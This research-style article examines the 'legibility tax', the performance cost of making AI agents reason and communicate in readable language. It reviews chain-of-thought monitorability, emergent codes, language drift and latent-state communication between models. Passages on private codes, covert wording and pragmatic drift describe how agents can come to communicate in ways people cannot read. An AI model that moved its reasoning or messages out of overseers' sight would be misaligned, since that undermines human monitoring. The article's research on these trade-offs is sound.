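# The performance cost of making AI agents communicate and reason in natural language

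## What the legibility tax is and how to measure it

The legibility tax is the performance that an AI system loses because people must be able to read its messages or its reasoning. The term comes from research that trained models to write solutions a weaker model could check. Most systems built from language models now communicate and reason in text. They could instead use the vectors of numbers that models compute internally, which two copies of a model can exchange and a single model can pass to its own next step. Nobody can read those vectors directly, so a developer who insists on text may be giving up capability so that people can see what the system is doing. The tax can also be zero, or negative where readable text helps the system.

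The size of the legibility tax affects whether developers will accept it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, wrote about the tax on making models safer in general in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). He thought that even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive in a market where customers can switch easily, but that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems doing safety research, which have no customers to lose.

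### How a language model turns vectors into text

A language model reads and writes tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each usually a word or part of one. The model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, which a stack of layers then transforms. A layer's output at a given token position is called a hidden state. The model turns the final layer's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling step picks one. That token becomes the next input, and the cycle repeats. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process as a path through a continuous space that the model projects back into words at each step.

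Sampling discards much of the information in the model's final hidden state. That state can reflect several possible continuations and how likely each one is, but only the identity of the sampled token is fed back into the model.

Some of the rest survives in the KV cache, which stores a pair of vectors (a key and a value) for every earlier token at every layer. The model can use these vectors when it processes later tokens. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes two phases in which the cache fills up. The model processes the whole prompt in parallel during prefill, then adds one token and its set of cache entries at a time during decoding.

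A limit of the cache explains much of why written reasoning helps. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that later tokens can use a state from a given layer only in the layers above it, and that the top layer's output never enters the cache. In a 32-layer model, if layer 20 computes an intermediate result, layers 21 to 32 can use it at later positions, but layers 1 to 20 cannot. To process that result through all its layers, an ordinary model has to write it down as a token.

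Even less information passes between two agents that exchange text. The receiver gets the sender's tokens but not its cache, so anything the sender didn't write down is lost.

### Readable and free channels

A readable channel carries ordinary human language, code or mathematics. A free channel does not have to be readable. It may carry hidden states, invented tokens or a code that the models developed in training, or even plain English if the models end up using it.

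Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes as text before its answer. Latent reasoning is intermediate reasoning that stays in hidden states. According to *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the two differ in one operation. Both transform the current state at each step, but chain of thought then decodes it into a token, while latent reasoning passes it directly to the next step. Coconut, for example, feeds the last hidden state back as the next input. In latent communication, one model passes hidden states or a KV cache to another instead of a text message. Interlat, introduced in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), uses a small trained adapter to rescale the sender's final-layer states, then inserts them between two marker tokens in the receiver's input.

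Researchers do not share a standard for what counts as readable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades the legibility of a reasoning trace from 0 to 4. Gibberish and fluent reasoning in a language other than the prompt's both score 0, while a trace that the user can follow throughout scores 4, even if it is wrong or wanders. The paper separately grades coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) penalises length, repetition and backtracking, and checks whether a weaker model can continue from a partial trace. A clear but long-winded trace would do well on the first paper's legibility scale and badly on the second paper's test. Two experiments can therefore report different taxes because they define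 readability differently.

Measuring the tax also requires distinguishing legibility from coverage, because a model may write perfectly clear sentences while doing much of the work in its hidden states. An experiment that enforces only clear sentences will measure a small tax, but the developer will gain little insight into the model's reasoning.

### The bandwidth arithmetic

The usual argument for free channels starts by comparing the size of a token with the size of a hidden state. Picking one token from a vocabulary of V entries conveys at most log₂ V bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no distinction. That is 15 bits for a vocabulary of 32,768 and slightly over 17 for one of 150,000. A hidden state made of 2,560 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 2,560 × 16 = 40,960 bits. Zhu and colleagues compare 40,960 bits with 15 and get a ratio of roughly 2,700 to one.

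The bound also applies to whole messages. *StateBridge* (2026) calculates that a 64-token message with a vocabulary of about 150,000 can carry at most 1,101 bits to the receiver, however much information the sender's 64 hidden states contained. The receiver cannot distinguish between two sets of hidden states that produce the same text.

The factor of 2,700 is not the size of the tax, partly because the larger number behind it counts the memory a hidden state occupies rather than the distinctions it conveys. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more careful formula. If a vector has d effective coordinates, and each can take B values that the receiver can tell apart, its capacity is d × log₂ B bits. Nine coordinates with four distinguishable values each give 18 bits, more than a token from a vocabulary of 150,000. So a hidden state can easily hold more than a token, but holding thousands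 of times more would require hundreds or thousands of independent coordinates whose values the receiver can distinguish finely.

Some evidence suggests that the amount of information in a model's hidden states is limited. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy (the information content) of hidden states in Llama 3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, at positions from the first token to the 1,024th. Within a layer, the estimate rose as the preceding text grew, then levelled off. The estimates depend on the compression network used to make them, so the levelling-off is more informative than any particular value.

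Text can also run longer. At 15 bits each, about 2,731 tokens equal the raw size of one such hidden state, and Yu and colleagues note that a written trace for a hard problem may span thousands of tokens. Each token requires a pass through the model, so the question becomes how much a given amount of computing achieves, which the ratio of bits per position does not measure.

Many tasks need very few bits. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) studies how much an agent must store in its notes to keep track of a changing situation. The theoretical minimum is 110 to 281 bits, which would fit in 7 to 17 tokens if the agent used every token at full efficiency. Notes in natural language took about 20 tokens for each component of the situation. A more compact code reduced that to about 10.5, but the model reading the notes decoded it less reliably.

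That last result points to the most important reason that capacity and tax differ. During pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, the model gets extensive practice with human language but none with hidden states as input. Wang and colleagues say that an existing model therefore has to be trained before it can use their feedback of hidden states. Liu warns that a larger KV cache may harm even a receiver of the same design if its positions or layers do not line up. Language is redundant, but every pretrained model can already make use of that redundancy.

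### Two measures of the tax

The gap at equal compute is the score with the free channel minus the score with the readable channel when both use the same amount of compute. The compute ratio at equal score is the compute used with the readable channel divided by the compute used with the free channel when both reach the same score.

In a made-up example, suppose a system scores 70% with a readable channel and 74% with an unrestricted one when each uses 1,000 units of compute, and the readable version needs 1,600 units to reach 74%. The legibility tax is then 4 points at equal compute, or 1.6 times the compute at equal scores. If readability helped, the gap would be negative and the ratio would be below 1.

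The score gap at a fixed compute budget and the ratio of compute needed to reach the same score don't determine each other. The relationship between them depends on how fast the readable system's score rises with extra compute. If the readable system needed 3,000 units to reach 74%, the gap at 1,000 units would still be 4 points, but the ratio would be 3. If it levelled off at 73%, no amount of compute would close the gap, and the ratio would have no finite value. Near the top of a test, both systems may score 99% at a large budget even though one of them could have reached that score with half the compute.

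Leike proposed the same pair of measures for alignment in general and preferred the one in compute, because it translates into money. He counts only the extra spending, so a factor of 1.6 is a 60% tax in his terms, and having to sample two answers every time and keep the better one is a 100% tax. (His other example, sampling four answers on a tenth of all tasks, comes out in his text at 40%. Only three of the four samples are extra, so it should be 30%.)

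"Compute" needs a definition each time it is used, because it can mean arithmetic operations at the time of answering, tokens, elapsed time or the resources used in training, and a method can do better on one of these measures and worse on another. A latent message may save the sender from writing text and the receiver from reading it, but Liu observes that moving a large cache over a slow network can take longer than the computation it replaces. In that case, the latent message would use fewer operations than text but take more time.

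The legibility tax is different from the similarly named "monitorability tax". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a smaller model reasoning at length can often match a larger one reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra inference compute this takes and the small loss of capability compared with spending that compute on the larger model. Both models reason in text, so the comparison measures what it takes to make readable reasoning more revealing, but not how much performance would improve if the reasoning didn't have to be readable.

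### Four experimental designs

The design that is easiest to run uses one trained model and changes only what it may do while generating. For example, the experimenter can block every token outside a permitted language, or turn a free channel off and on. The weights, the questions and the compute per question must stay the same, even when one condition leads to longer answers. The main threat to the measurement is that one condition may be unfamiliar to the model. If training allowed the model to mix languages freely, a ban at test time will lower its performance partly because the ban is new, and the tax will look too large. If an ordinary model suddenly receives hidden states, the free channel will look worse than it is, and the tax will look too small.

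Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by training a model for both modes. The model has a billion parameters and writes ordinary tokens, but it can also feed its top hidden state back in along with each token. In the version trained on 400 billion tokens, after instruction tuning, turning the feedback on raised the score from 67.9% to 71.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.5% to 47.2% on HumanEval, a programming test.

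The alternative is to train two architectures on the same data, one with the free channel and one without. The experimenter should match parameter count, data, training and inference compute, and tuning effort, where the standard design has a head start of years. The same work on hidden-state feedback includes such a baseline, a standard model trained on 400 billion tokens, which scored 68.4% on GSM8K and 44.9% on HumanEval. The feedback model beat it by 2.6 points on mathematics and 2.4 on programming, whereas turning feedback on and off within one set of weights gave differences of 3.1 and 0.7. The programming gap is more than three times as large against the baseline because the feedback model beats the baseline on programming even with feedback turned off. Something in the extra training helped, and the two-architecture comparison counts that gain as part of the free channel's advantage.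 The extra passes also meant that training the feedback model used as much compute as ordinary training on 512 billion tokens, so the comparison matches data but not compute.

A deeper confound is the amount of computation. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wenshuo Wang, 2026) separates the content of the written trace, the path of the hidden states, and serial compute (computation that happens one step after another). Most experiments change at least two of these together. For example, a looped transformer runs the same layers several times, which adds depth without new parameters. It may beat a standard model because it computes for longer, not because its intermediate steps are free of language. In some experiments, replacing written reasoning with meaningless filler tokens preserved much of the benefit on certain tasks. A convincing comparison would match serial compute,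 or add a third condition that gets the extra compute without the language-free channel. Hidden-state feedback meets this standard fairly well, since each generated token passes through the same number of layers with or without it and the added arithmetic is under 1%.

For reasoning that stays in text, the natural way to measure the tax is to train one model twice, with and without a reward for readability. The run without it uses outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer and ignores how the reasoning is written. Both runs should start from the same checkpoint and use the same problems, the same reward for correctness, and the same number of training steps and reasoning tokens. Adding any second objective affects training, and a badly weighted one can lower the score for reasons that have little to do with readability. The result also depends on how the reward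 defines readability. A reward based on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* would favor brevity, while one based on the Emmons rubric would not.

The comparison can also fail less noticeably, when the model trained without a readability reward writes readable text anyway. Emmons and colleagues graded the reasoning of five models on hard problems and found average legibility between 97% and nearly 100%. If the run without the reward produces text that legible, the two versions will hardly differ. A performance gap near zero would then show that readability barely reduced performance under that training, but it would be little evidence of how well a model could perform with an unreadable channel.

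To measure the legibility tax between agents, an experimenter can keep the same agents and replace their text messages with hidden states or a KV cache. Liu asks for a text baseline with the same number of model calls and the same access to information. Equal access is easy to violate because a relayed cache can contain the sender's entire prompt, which a short written message leaves out.

Even a properly matched gain may not come from the message's content. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested this by giving the receiver a cache from a different question. In one case, on a set of medical exam questions, this lowered the receiver's score by only 0.4 points, while overwriting the cache with zeros lowered it by 14.7. The larger drop is therefore not good evidence of communication, because the receiver needed a well-formed cache but it mattered little which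 question the cache came from. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) used a similar control on a set of harder mathematics problems. One model kept 8.3 points of a 15-point gain when the message came from another problem. Such controls show whether a free channel transmits anything useful, but measuring the tax still requires a comparison with text.

### What "the gap grows with scale" would mean

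A small legibility tax on today's models would not be reassuring if it rose with every generation. Researchers can test whether the tax grows with scale by measuring the gap at equal compute, on the same tasks, across a family of models that differ only in size. The gap grows with scale if it rises from each size to the next by more than it varies between repeated training runs of the same model. A gap that rises from −5 points to −1 is growing in this sense, even though readable text is still ahead.

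That definition leaves several choices open. "Size" may mean parameters or training compute. The budget for answering also needs a rule, because a fixed number of operations produces fewer tokens with a larger model. The choice of units can also change the conclusion. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a small model scores 50% with text and 54% with a free channel, while a large one scores 90% and 93%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 3, but the share of errors that the free channel removes rises from 8% to 30%. The compute ratio could move in either direction. Anyone claiming that the tax grows should therefore state the measure and use tasks that leave room for improvement at every model size.

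Two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend. On GSM8K, Zhang and Emu found that a model with 4 billion parameters scored 5.2 points higher with latent messages made for the problem at hand than with messages from another problem, while a model with 8 billion scored 2.3 points lower. A line through those two results would predict that latent messages become steadily more harmful as models grow, but the evidence is too thin to support that. OpenAI's study of monitorability had a better design, with a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, but OpenAI trained each model only once. The medium-sized model fell well off the trend, and a single run could not show whether size or chance was responsible.

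## Agents that invent a code, and agents held to English

Before language models could hold a useful conversation, researchers were training small neural networks to communicate with each other. Most of these agents started with no language. They had a communication channel, a task that neither could solve alone and a reward for solving it, and they developed a code during training. Researchers call this emergent communication. An experimenter can let the code develop freely or push it towards English and compare the rewards, so these experiments provide early evidence on the legibility tax.

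### How two agents learn a code

Many of the experiments use a referential game. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) uses a version with two images. The speaker sees both images and is told which one is the target. It sends a short sequence of symbols, which mean nothing when training starts. The listener sees the same images but isn't told the target, and uses the symbols to pick one. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the pick is right and −1 if it is wrong.

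At first the symbols are random and the listener guesses. When a guess succeeds, training makes the speaker more likely to send that message for similar targets and the listener more likely to respond to it in the same way. Over many games, these chance successes develop into a shared code. The reward depends only on whether the listener picks the right target, so training doesn't favour words a person would understand.

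Learning by trial and error is slow, because a sensible message earns no reward until the listener has learned to respond to it. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways of training the sender. In the first, called RIAL, the sender chooses a discrete message as it would any other action, and learns from the reward. The second, DIAL, connects the sender's output directly to the receiver's input during training, so that messages are real numbers. The receiver's error passes back through this connection as a gradient, which shows how each number in the message should change. After training, the system rounds each number to a single bit. This rounding lost little, because noise added to the messages during training had pushed the numbers towards two well-separated values.

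In one test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit. They could exchange four one-bit messages, enough to distinguish 16 possibilities. DIAL reached the best possible performance and RIAL failed to learn. Foerster and colleagues explain the advantage of gradients with a simplified game, in which the reward is 1 or −1 depending on a bit that the sender sees, a bit that the receiver sees and the receiver's action. Until the receiver uses the message, the average reward is zero whatever the message, so trial and error gives the sender no reason to prefer one message to another. The gradient depends on what the receiver saw and did in each game, so it doesn't average to zero.

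After training, RIAL and DIAL both sent single bits, and neither code was meant to be readable. They differed only in how they learned. Other systems, such as CommNet, keep sending vectors after training, and *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) contrasts CommNet with both methods. When a system like CommNet beats one that sends words, some of its lead may come from easier training rather than from richer messages.

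### Invented codes that people cannot read

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, studied whether a code that agents invent comes to resemble human language by itself. One agent, the answerer, saw one of 64 objects, each with a colour, a shape and a style that could take four values apiece. The other agent, the questioner, couldn't see the object but knew which two attributes it had to report. In each of two rounds, the questioner sent one symbol and the answerer replied with one. The agents trained on 80% of the objects and were tested on the rest.

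With 64 symbols available to each agent, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols. The agents were right on every training object but on only 25.6% of the new ones, which had no assigned pair. Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to three question symbols and 12 answer symbols, one for each attribute and one for each value. The agents made the meaning of the second answer depend on the first, whereas a person designing the code would probably give each symbol one fixed meaning. Accuracy on new objects reached only 38.5%.

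The code became orderly when the answerer had just four symbols and lost its memory between rounds. A symbol then had to mean the same thing in either round, so the questioner learned one symbol for "shape", one for "colour" and one for "style", and the answerer learned a consistent reply for each value. Accuracy was still 100% on training objects and rose to 74.4% on new ones. (The test was small. The three percentages match 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78, which is what 13 objects and six possible tasks would give.)

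Restricting the channel therefore did not lower these agents' accuracy on familiar objects, and it almost tripled their accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The restriction limited vocabulary and memory, though, and did not require any agent to use English. A person could read the final code only after working out a small dictionary for it. The result suggests that using separate symbols for separate properties, as human language does, helps agents deal with new cases.

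### Negotiators kept close to English

Other researchers took agents that had already learned English and trained them on a task. If the reward depends only on success, the way the agents use words tends to move away from ordinary English, a change researchers call language drift.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, ran into the problem with negotiating agents. Two agents had to split a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items, totalling 10 points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. One agent then practised against a frozen copy of the imitation model and learned from its scores. The experimenters froze the partner because the dialogue diverged from human language when they updated both agents. They also had the learning agent go back to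 imitating human dialogues after every four reward-based updates.

With these safeguards, the reward-trained agent averaged 7.1 points against the imitation model's 4.2, whereas two imitation models playing each other averaged 5.4 and 5.5. The paper is evidence that drift happens, but it reports no score for a pair whose language had drifted, so it does not show whether the agents would have negotiated better by abandoning English.

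Another of the paper's results suggests that the agents had plenty to gain without doing so. Lewis and colleagues had the imitation model plan ahead without changing its weights. Before each turn, it generated ten candidate messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each and sent the most promising one. It averaged 7.3 points against the ordinary imitation model, slightly more than the reward-trained agent, but required extra computation for every message. It also did better with people, averaging 5.2 points to the ordinary imitation model's 4.7. The reward-trained agent averaged 4.3 with people, who more often walked away without a deal.

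### Where English cost reward

Lazaridou and colleagues measured the cost directly with their referential game. The images were cartoon scenes, and in the harder half of the test the two images in each pair were similar. One speaker could invent a code from 100 symbols. The others learned English from human-written captions of the scenes, and differed in how they combined this with the game. Each speaker then played with the listener it had trained with, and with people.

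| Speaker | Correct with its own listener | Correct with people |
|---|---|---|
| Invented code | 98% | 50% |
| Learns captions and the game together, with little weight on captions | 94% | 71% |
| Picks one of 20 generated captions, guided by reward alone | 92% | 81% |
| Picks one of 20 generated captions, guided also by the caption model's probabilities and a predicted listener | 83% | 86% |
| Writes captions without any training on the game | 77% | 78% |

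With its own listener, the invented code scored 4 to 21 points higher than the English speakers. The fairest comparison is with the two speakers that picked among captions, which trailed by 6 and 15 points. Even those gaps partly reflect a limit that has little to do with English, since a speaker with only 20 captions to choose from may not have a good one. On easier pairs of images, the caption-picker guided by reward alone scored 99%, the same as the invented code. The two ends of the range are worse estimates of the effect of using English. The speaker that trailed by 4 points had drifted partly away from English and produced messages such as "mike is jenny on the the tent". The speaker that trailed by 21 points had never learned the game and didn't take the second image into account, so it often described something that both images contained.

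People scored 50% with the invented code, no better than guessing. The code beat the better caption-picker by 6 points with a trained listener but trailed it by 31 points with a human one.

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. In structural drift, the messages stop being grammatical. In semantic drift, the words no longer fit the picture, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. Pragmatic drift is harder to notice because the sentence is fluent and true, but the agents take it to mean more than a person would. One speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both images. The listener still picked the right image because the two agents had come to associate the sentence with some further detail.

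To isolate pragmatic drift, the researchers made a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target. When training changed just the part that chose the caption, the agents' own listener was right 88% of the time and people were right 92% of the time. When training could also change how both agents processed the images, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. Some of the listener's gain may reflect better vision. The drop among people is harder to explain that way, and suggests that the agents had developed private meanings for the human-written captions. Agents can thus use a code of their own even in plain English, and a test of fluency would not detect it.

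### Where language made training work better

Preventing drift can also raise the reward. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) set up a game in which one agent translated a French sentence into English and a second translated that English into German. The agents trained separately on transcripts of talks, then together on image captions, with a reward for the German alone. The translation setup let the researchers check both the English message and the German translation against references using BLEU, which scores how closely a translation's wording matches the reference from 0 to 100.

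| Joint training | BLEU of the English message | BLEU of the final German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent changes | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both change, rewarded for the German alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both change, with added rewards for fluent English that matches the image | 24.75 | 28.08 |

The free agents ended up sending messages like "table table table table", and one pair used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 cases. The free agents' German was about 2 points better than that of the pair whose English speaker was frozen, so keeping the English readable by forbidding change lowered performance. But the agents rewarded for good English beat the free agents by 3.6 points.

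Lee and colleagues suggest that the added rewards narrowed the search, so that training settled on a more stable way of communicating. The rewards also brought in outside knowledge, because they came from models trained on additional text and images, including captions much like those in the test. That can't be the whole explanation, since a fluency reward based only on Wikipedia text, with no images, still gave a score of 26.88. The experimenters also capped each English message at the length of the French sentence, because free agents otherwise repeated words at great length, and the cap may have lowered the free code's score. A single model trained to translate French directly into German scored 30.73, so even the best pair lost some translation quality by passing through a message.

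For agents that start with no language, researchers have tried to attach the invented symbols to human words during training, which they call grounding. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), the speaker in a referential game also had to label images with their conventional names. The agents still learned to communicate perfectly, and many of their symbols became readable. Grounding did not reduce performance there, but a game that agents can play perfectly is too easy to reveal a difference.

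Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, applied grounding to tasks that unfold over many steps. In one, agents with limited vision searched a grid for prey. In the other, agents with different abilities carried out a simulated search and rescue. The researchers first had large language models play both tasks while talking to each other in English, and recorded what they wrote in each situation. They then trained small agents to succeed at the task while keeping their messages close to that English. The quantity that training minimised was

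L = L_RL + λ L_sup

where L_RL measures failure at the task and L_sup is larger the further an agent's message is from a vector representing the recorded sentence. The number λ sets how much the resemblance counts.

IC3Net is the natural comparison because it has a similar design but no language term. In the easier version of the prey search, its agents and the grounded agents finished about equally fast. On a larger grid and in search and rescue, the grounded agents needed fewer steps after the same amount of training, and in search and rescue they beat every other method tested. Their results also varied less across the three training runs.

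It is debatable how far this counts as a negative legibility tax. The messages were still vectors of 256 numbers. A person would read each one as the recorded sentence with the closest vector, and would miss any other information in it. The recorded games also came from competent players, and Li and colleagues think the agents learned good moves as well as good messages from the language term. This is their explanation for why earlier attempts to ground messages in agents' observations lowered performance and theirs did not. A stricter test would let the unconstrained agents learn from the same recorded games.

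### What 2025 and 2026 added

In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues removed the first of these doubts by having agents send actual words. They defined a small language for each task. In a prey search, for example, an agent could report that it saw prey to the north or east. A rule-based program produced correct descriptions of what each agent saw, and the agents practised writing and understanding such descriptions while they learned to act. These agents outperformed agents with the same basic design that sent unconstrained vectors. They also outperformed agents trained to make their vectors more like those of sentences, much as Li and colleagues had done.

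This is a clearer case of readable messages performing better, but the language did more than make the messages readable. Its designers included only what mattered for the task, so every practice description also directed the agents' attention to those things. Toquebiau and colleagues regard this as a benefit of language and report that it gave the agents more informative internal representations. But it confounds measurement of the tax, because agents could in principle learn from the descriptions and still send messages in a code they invented.

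Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, assume that task performance, short messages and readability trade off against each other. Their agents compress messages into discrete symbols, and training aligns the symbols with human concepts using text from a language model. Another training objective keeps the symbols consistent across agents. Du, Wu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on all three measures. This suggests that readability doesn't greatly reduce performance in these tasks, although the method changes compression, consistency and readability together, so the gain can't be credited to readability alone.

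### Working with new partners

The most dependable advantage of a readable code is that people who didn't train with the agents can use it. In the experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, people couldn't use the invented code. Some codes are easier to learn than others. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, found that human partners learned an agent's symbols faster and better when the symbols were meaningfully related to each other than when they were arbitrary.

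The evidence is more mixed for artificial partners. Li and colleagues teamed two of their small agents with an unfamiliar language model. In the two versions of the prey search, teams with grounded agents took an average of 8.5 and 15.5 steps, compared with 10.3 and 17.5 for teams whose agents used an ungrounded code. In search and rescue, the teams with grounded agents were slower, averaging 23.2 steps compared with 20.3. Each average comes from 24 games whose lengths varied widely, so differences of two or three steps could easily be due to chance. Toquebiau and colleagues report that agents trained with language adapted better to new partners than agents with invented codes.

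A related problem is that people phrase the same request in many ways. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) deals with this by training a network to compress messages written by a language model, then training an agent on the compressed messages. The agent could respond to sentences it had not seen in training.

### Why pretrained models may behave differently

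An agent trained from scratch has to learn English in addition to its task, while a private code develops as a by-product of learning the task. A pretrained language model already knows English and needs extra training to develop a private code. The cost that Lazaridou and colleagues measured could therefore be smaller, or absent, in language models that exchange messages.

The benefits may also shrink. In the work of Li and Toquebiau and their colleagues, language seems to have helped largely by teaching small agents what to notice and how to act. A pretrained model has already learned much of this from text, so it has less to gain from being held to English. The negative taxes found with small agents are therefore weak evidence that large models would show them too.

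The tasks also required very little communication. Four bits were enough to identify a digit, and a compass direction was enough to report where prey was. English can easily convey that much. Two agents working on a large program might have far more to tell each other, so any limit on what text can convey would matter more.

Pragmatic drift may depend more on how agents are trained than on their size. The private meaning of "Mike has a hat" arose because one speaker and one listener adapted to each other over many games. A general-purpose model that talks to many different people and systems has less opportunity to develop private meanings. Training two models together would restore that opportunity, and training a single model to write reasoning that only it will use might do the same.

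*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tried the referential game directly on pretrained models. A GPT model described a synthetic flag, and the receiver had to find it among ten. The receivers, four models and 15 people, did not know any special language the sender had developed. With natural five-word descriptions, the models averaged 80% accuracy and the people 85%. With covert wording of the same length, accuracy fell to 33% and 31%. In a third condition, aimed at efficiency, the sender could use only one word, and accuracy was 47% and 43%.

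The study concludes that models can develop variants of language that they understand better than people do. The averages barely show this, partly because one weak model, Pixtral, lowers them. The other three models averaged about 93% with natural wording, 55% with a single word and 40% with covert wording, which is 8, 12 and 9 points above people. Their lead was nearly as large with natural wording as with the other two, so most of it seems to come from being better at the game. Pretrained receivers that had not learned the sender's code did much worse when messages departed from natural language.

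Kottur, Lewis and Lee and their colleagues each tested only one size of agent, with recurrent layers of between 50 and 256 units, so their results don't show whether the performance lost by using English instead of an invented code grows with network size.

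## Language-model agents that exchange hidden states instead of messages

Language models can work together without using English or inventing a code if a developer with access to both models copies hidden states or a KV cache from one to the other. Several systems now do this, and their developers generally report that it is faster and more accurate than exchanging text. The speed and accuracy claims should be checked separately, because skipping written messages can save a lot of time even if the agents share no more information than they would in text.

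### How the vectors get from one model to another

CIPHER, which Pham and colleagues introduced in 2023 for debates between models, stays closest to text. Liu describes how it works. Instead of sampling one token, the sender averages the embeddings of every token in its vocabulary, weighted by probability:

m = Σ p(v) e(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v and e(v) is its embedding. If the sender gives "north" a probability of 60% and "east" 40%, the receiver gets 0.6 times the embedding of "north" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "east". CIPHER needs no training, but both models must use the same embedding table. The message conveys the sender's uncertainty about each word but not the computation that produced the probabilities.

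*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* tests a system called Interlat, in which one model writes a plan for a task and another carries it out. Interlat saves the sender's final-layer hidden state just before each token of the plan, then passes the sequence of states to the receiver in place of the words. The receiver has to learn to use these vectors, so during training the early positions in the message sometimes hold the embeddings of the plan's actual words, which the receiver can already process. Training without these embeddings lowered success on a set of household tasks from 70.5% to 33.1%, and removing the adapter that rescales the vectors lowered it to about 4%.

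Cache-to-Cache works with KV caches. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, have two different models read the same question. For each layer n of the receiver, a small trained network F combines the receiver's cache C with the cache S from the matching layer of the other model, and adds the result to the receiver's own:

new C_n = C_n + F_n(C_n, S_n)

A learned switch at each layer turns the correction on or off. Training changes only these small networks, not the two language models. The sending model generates no text, so the receiver gets the sender's representation of the question but no answer to it.

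LatentMAS, introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), needs no training. It runs several copies of one model in different roles, such as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each agent except the last runs for up to 80 steps, feeding its final hidden state back as its next input. Because final hidden states differ from input embeddings, the system first multiplies each one by a matrix calculated once from the model's input and output tables. In tests on three tasks, this conversion raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points. The agent then passes its entire cache, which covers both its prompt and its hidden steps, to the next agent, which places that cache in front of its own. The last agent writes its answer in text.

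| System | What the receiver gets | What needs training | Can the models differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | Averaged token embeddings | Nothing | Only if they share an embedding table |
| Interlat | Final-layer hidden states | Receiver and adapter; also the sender, for short messages | Yes, with a receiver trained for that sender |
| Cache-to-Cache | A cache corrected by another model's cache | The networks that join the caches | Yes, with new networks for each pair |
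| LatentMAS | The sender's whole KV cache | Nothing | No |
| HyLaT | Six hidden states and a short text | Both agents | Yes, with an extra adapter |

HyLaT, the hybrid in the last row, has the best-matched text baseline of the five and is described in detail later in this section.

### The size of a message

Identifying a token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 takes roughly 17 bits, so a 200-token message needs about 3,400 bits, or 425 bytes.

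The KV cache for the same 200 tokens is far larger. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has 36 layers. Each layer stores a key and a value for each of 8 heads, and each of those vectors consists of 128 numbers of 2 bytes. That gives

36 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token,

or about 29.5 megabytes for the message, which is some 69,000 times the size of the text. Sending only the final hidden state at each position would take about 1.6 megabytes.

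Most of this bulk is redundant. If the sender wrote the 200 tokens as ordinary text, a copy of the same model could rebuild the cache from those tokens and whatever the sender had read before them. Zou and colleagues use this equivalence to prove that an agent produces the same output whether it receives a cache or reprocesses the original input. A cache can give a receiver running the same model more information than the written message if the cache reflects earlier context that the message leaves out or contains hidden steps that never became tokens.

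An experiment by Fu and colleagues shows how much information about earlier text a model's cache entries can hold. A model scored 58.4% on questions alone and 63.4% when it read some worked examples first. The researchers then had the model read the examples and the question, but deleted the examples' part of the cache before it answered. It still scored 62.3%, so the cache entries for the question had kept most of the benefit of the examples.

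Size also affects speed. Liu gives a simple condition for when sending vectors saves time:

time saved > setup time + size ÷ bandwidth + alignment time + insertion time

A 29.5-megabyte cache takes about 0.24 seconds to send over a link of 1 gigabit per second and 2.4 seconds at 100 megabits per second. A model that generates 60 tokens per second needs 3.3 seconds to produce a 200-token message. Sending the cache would be much faster than generating the message on the faster link, but on the slower one the transfer would take up most of the time saved. Between two models on the same chip, the transfer takes almost no time.

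### Accuracy compared with text

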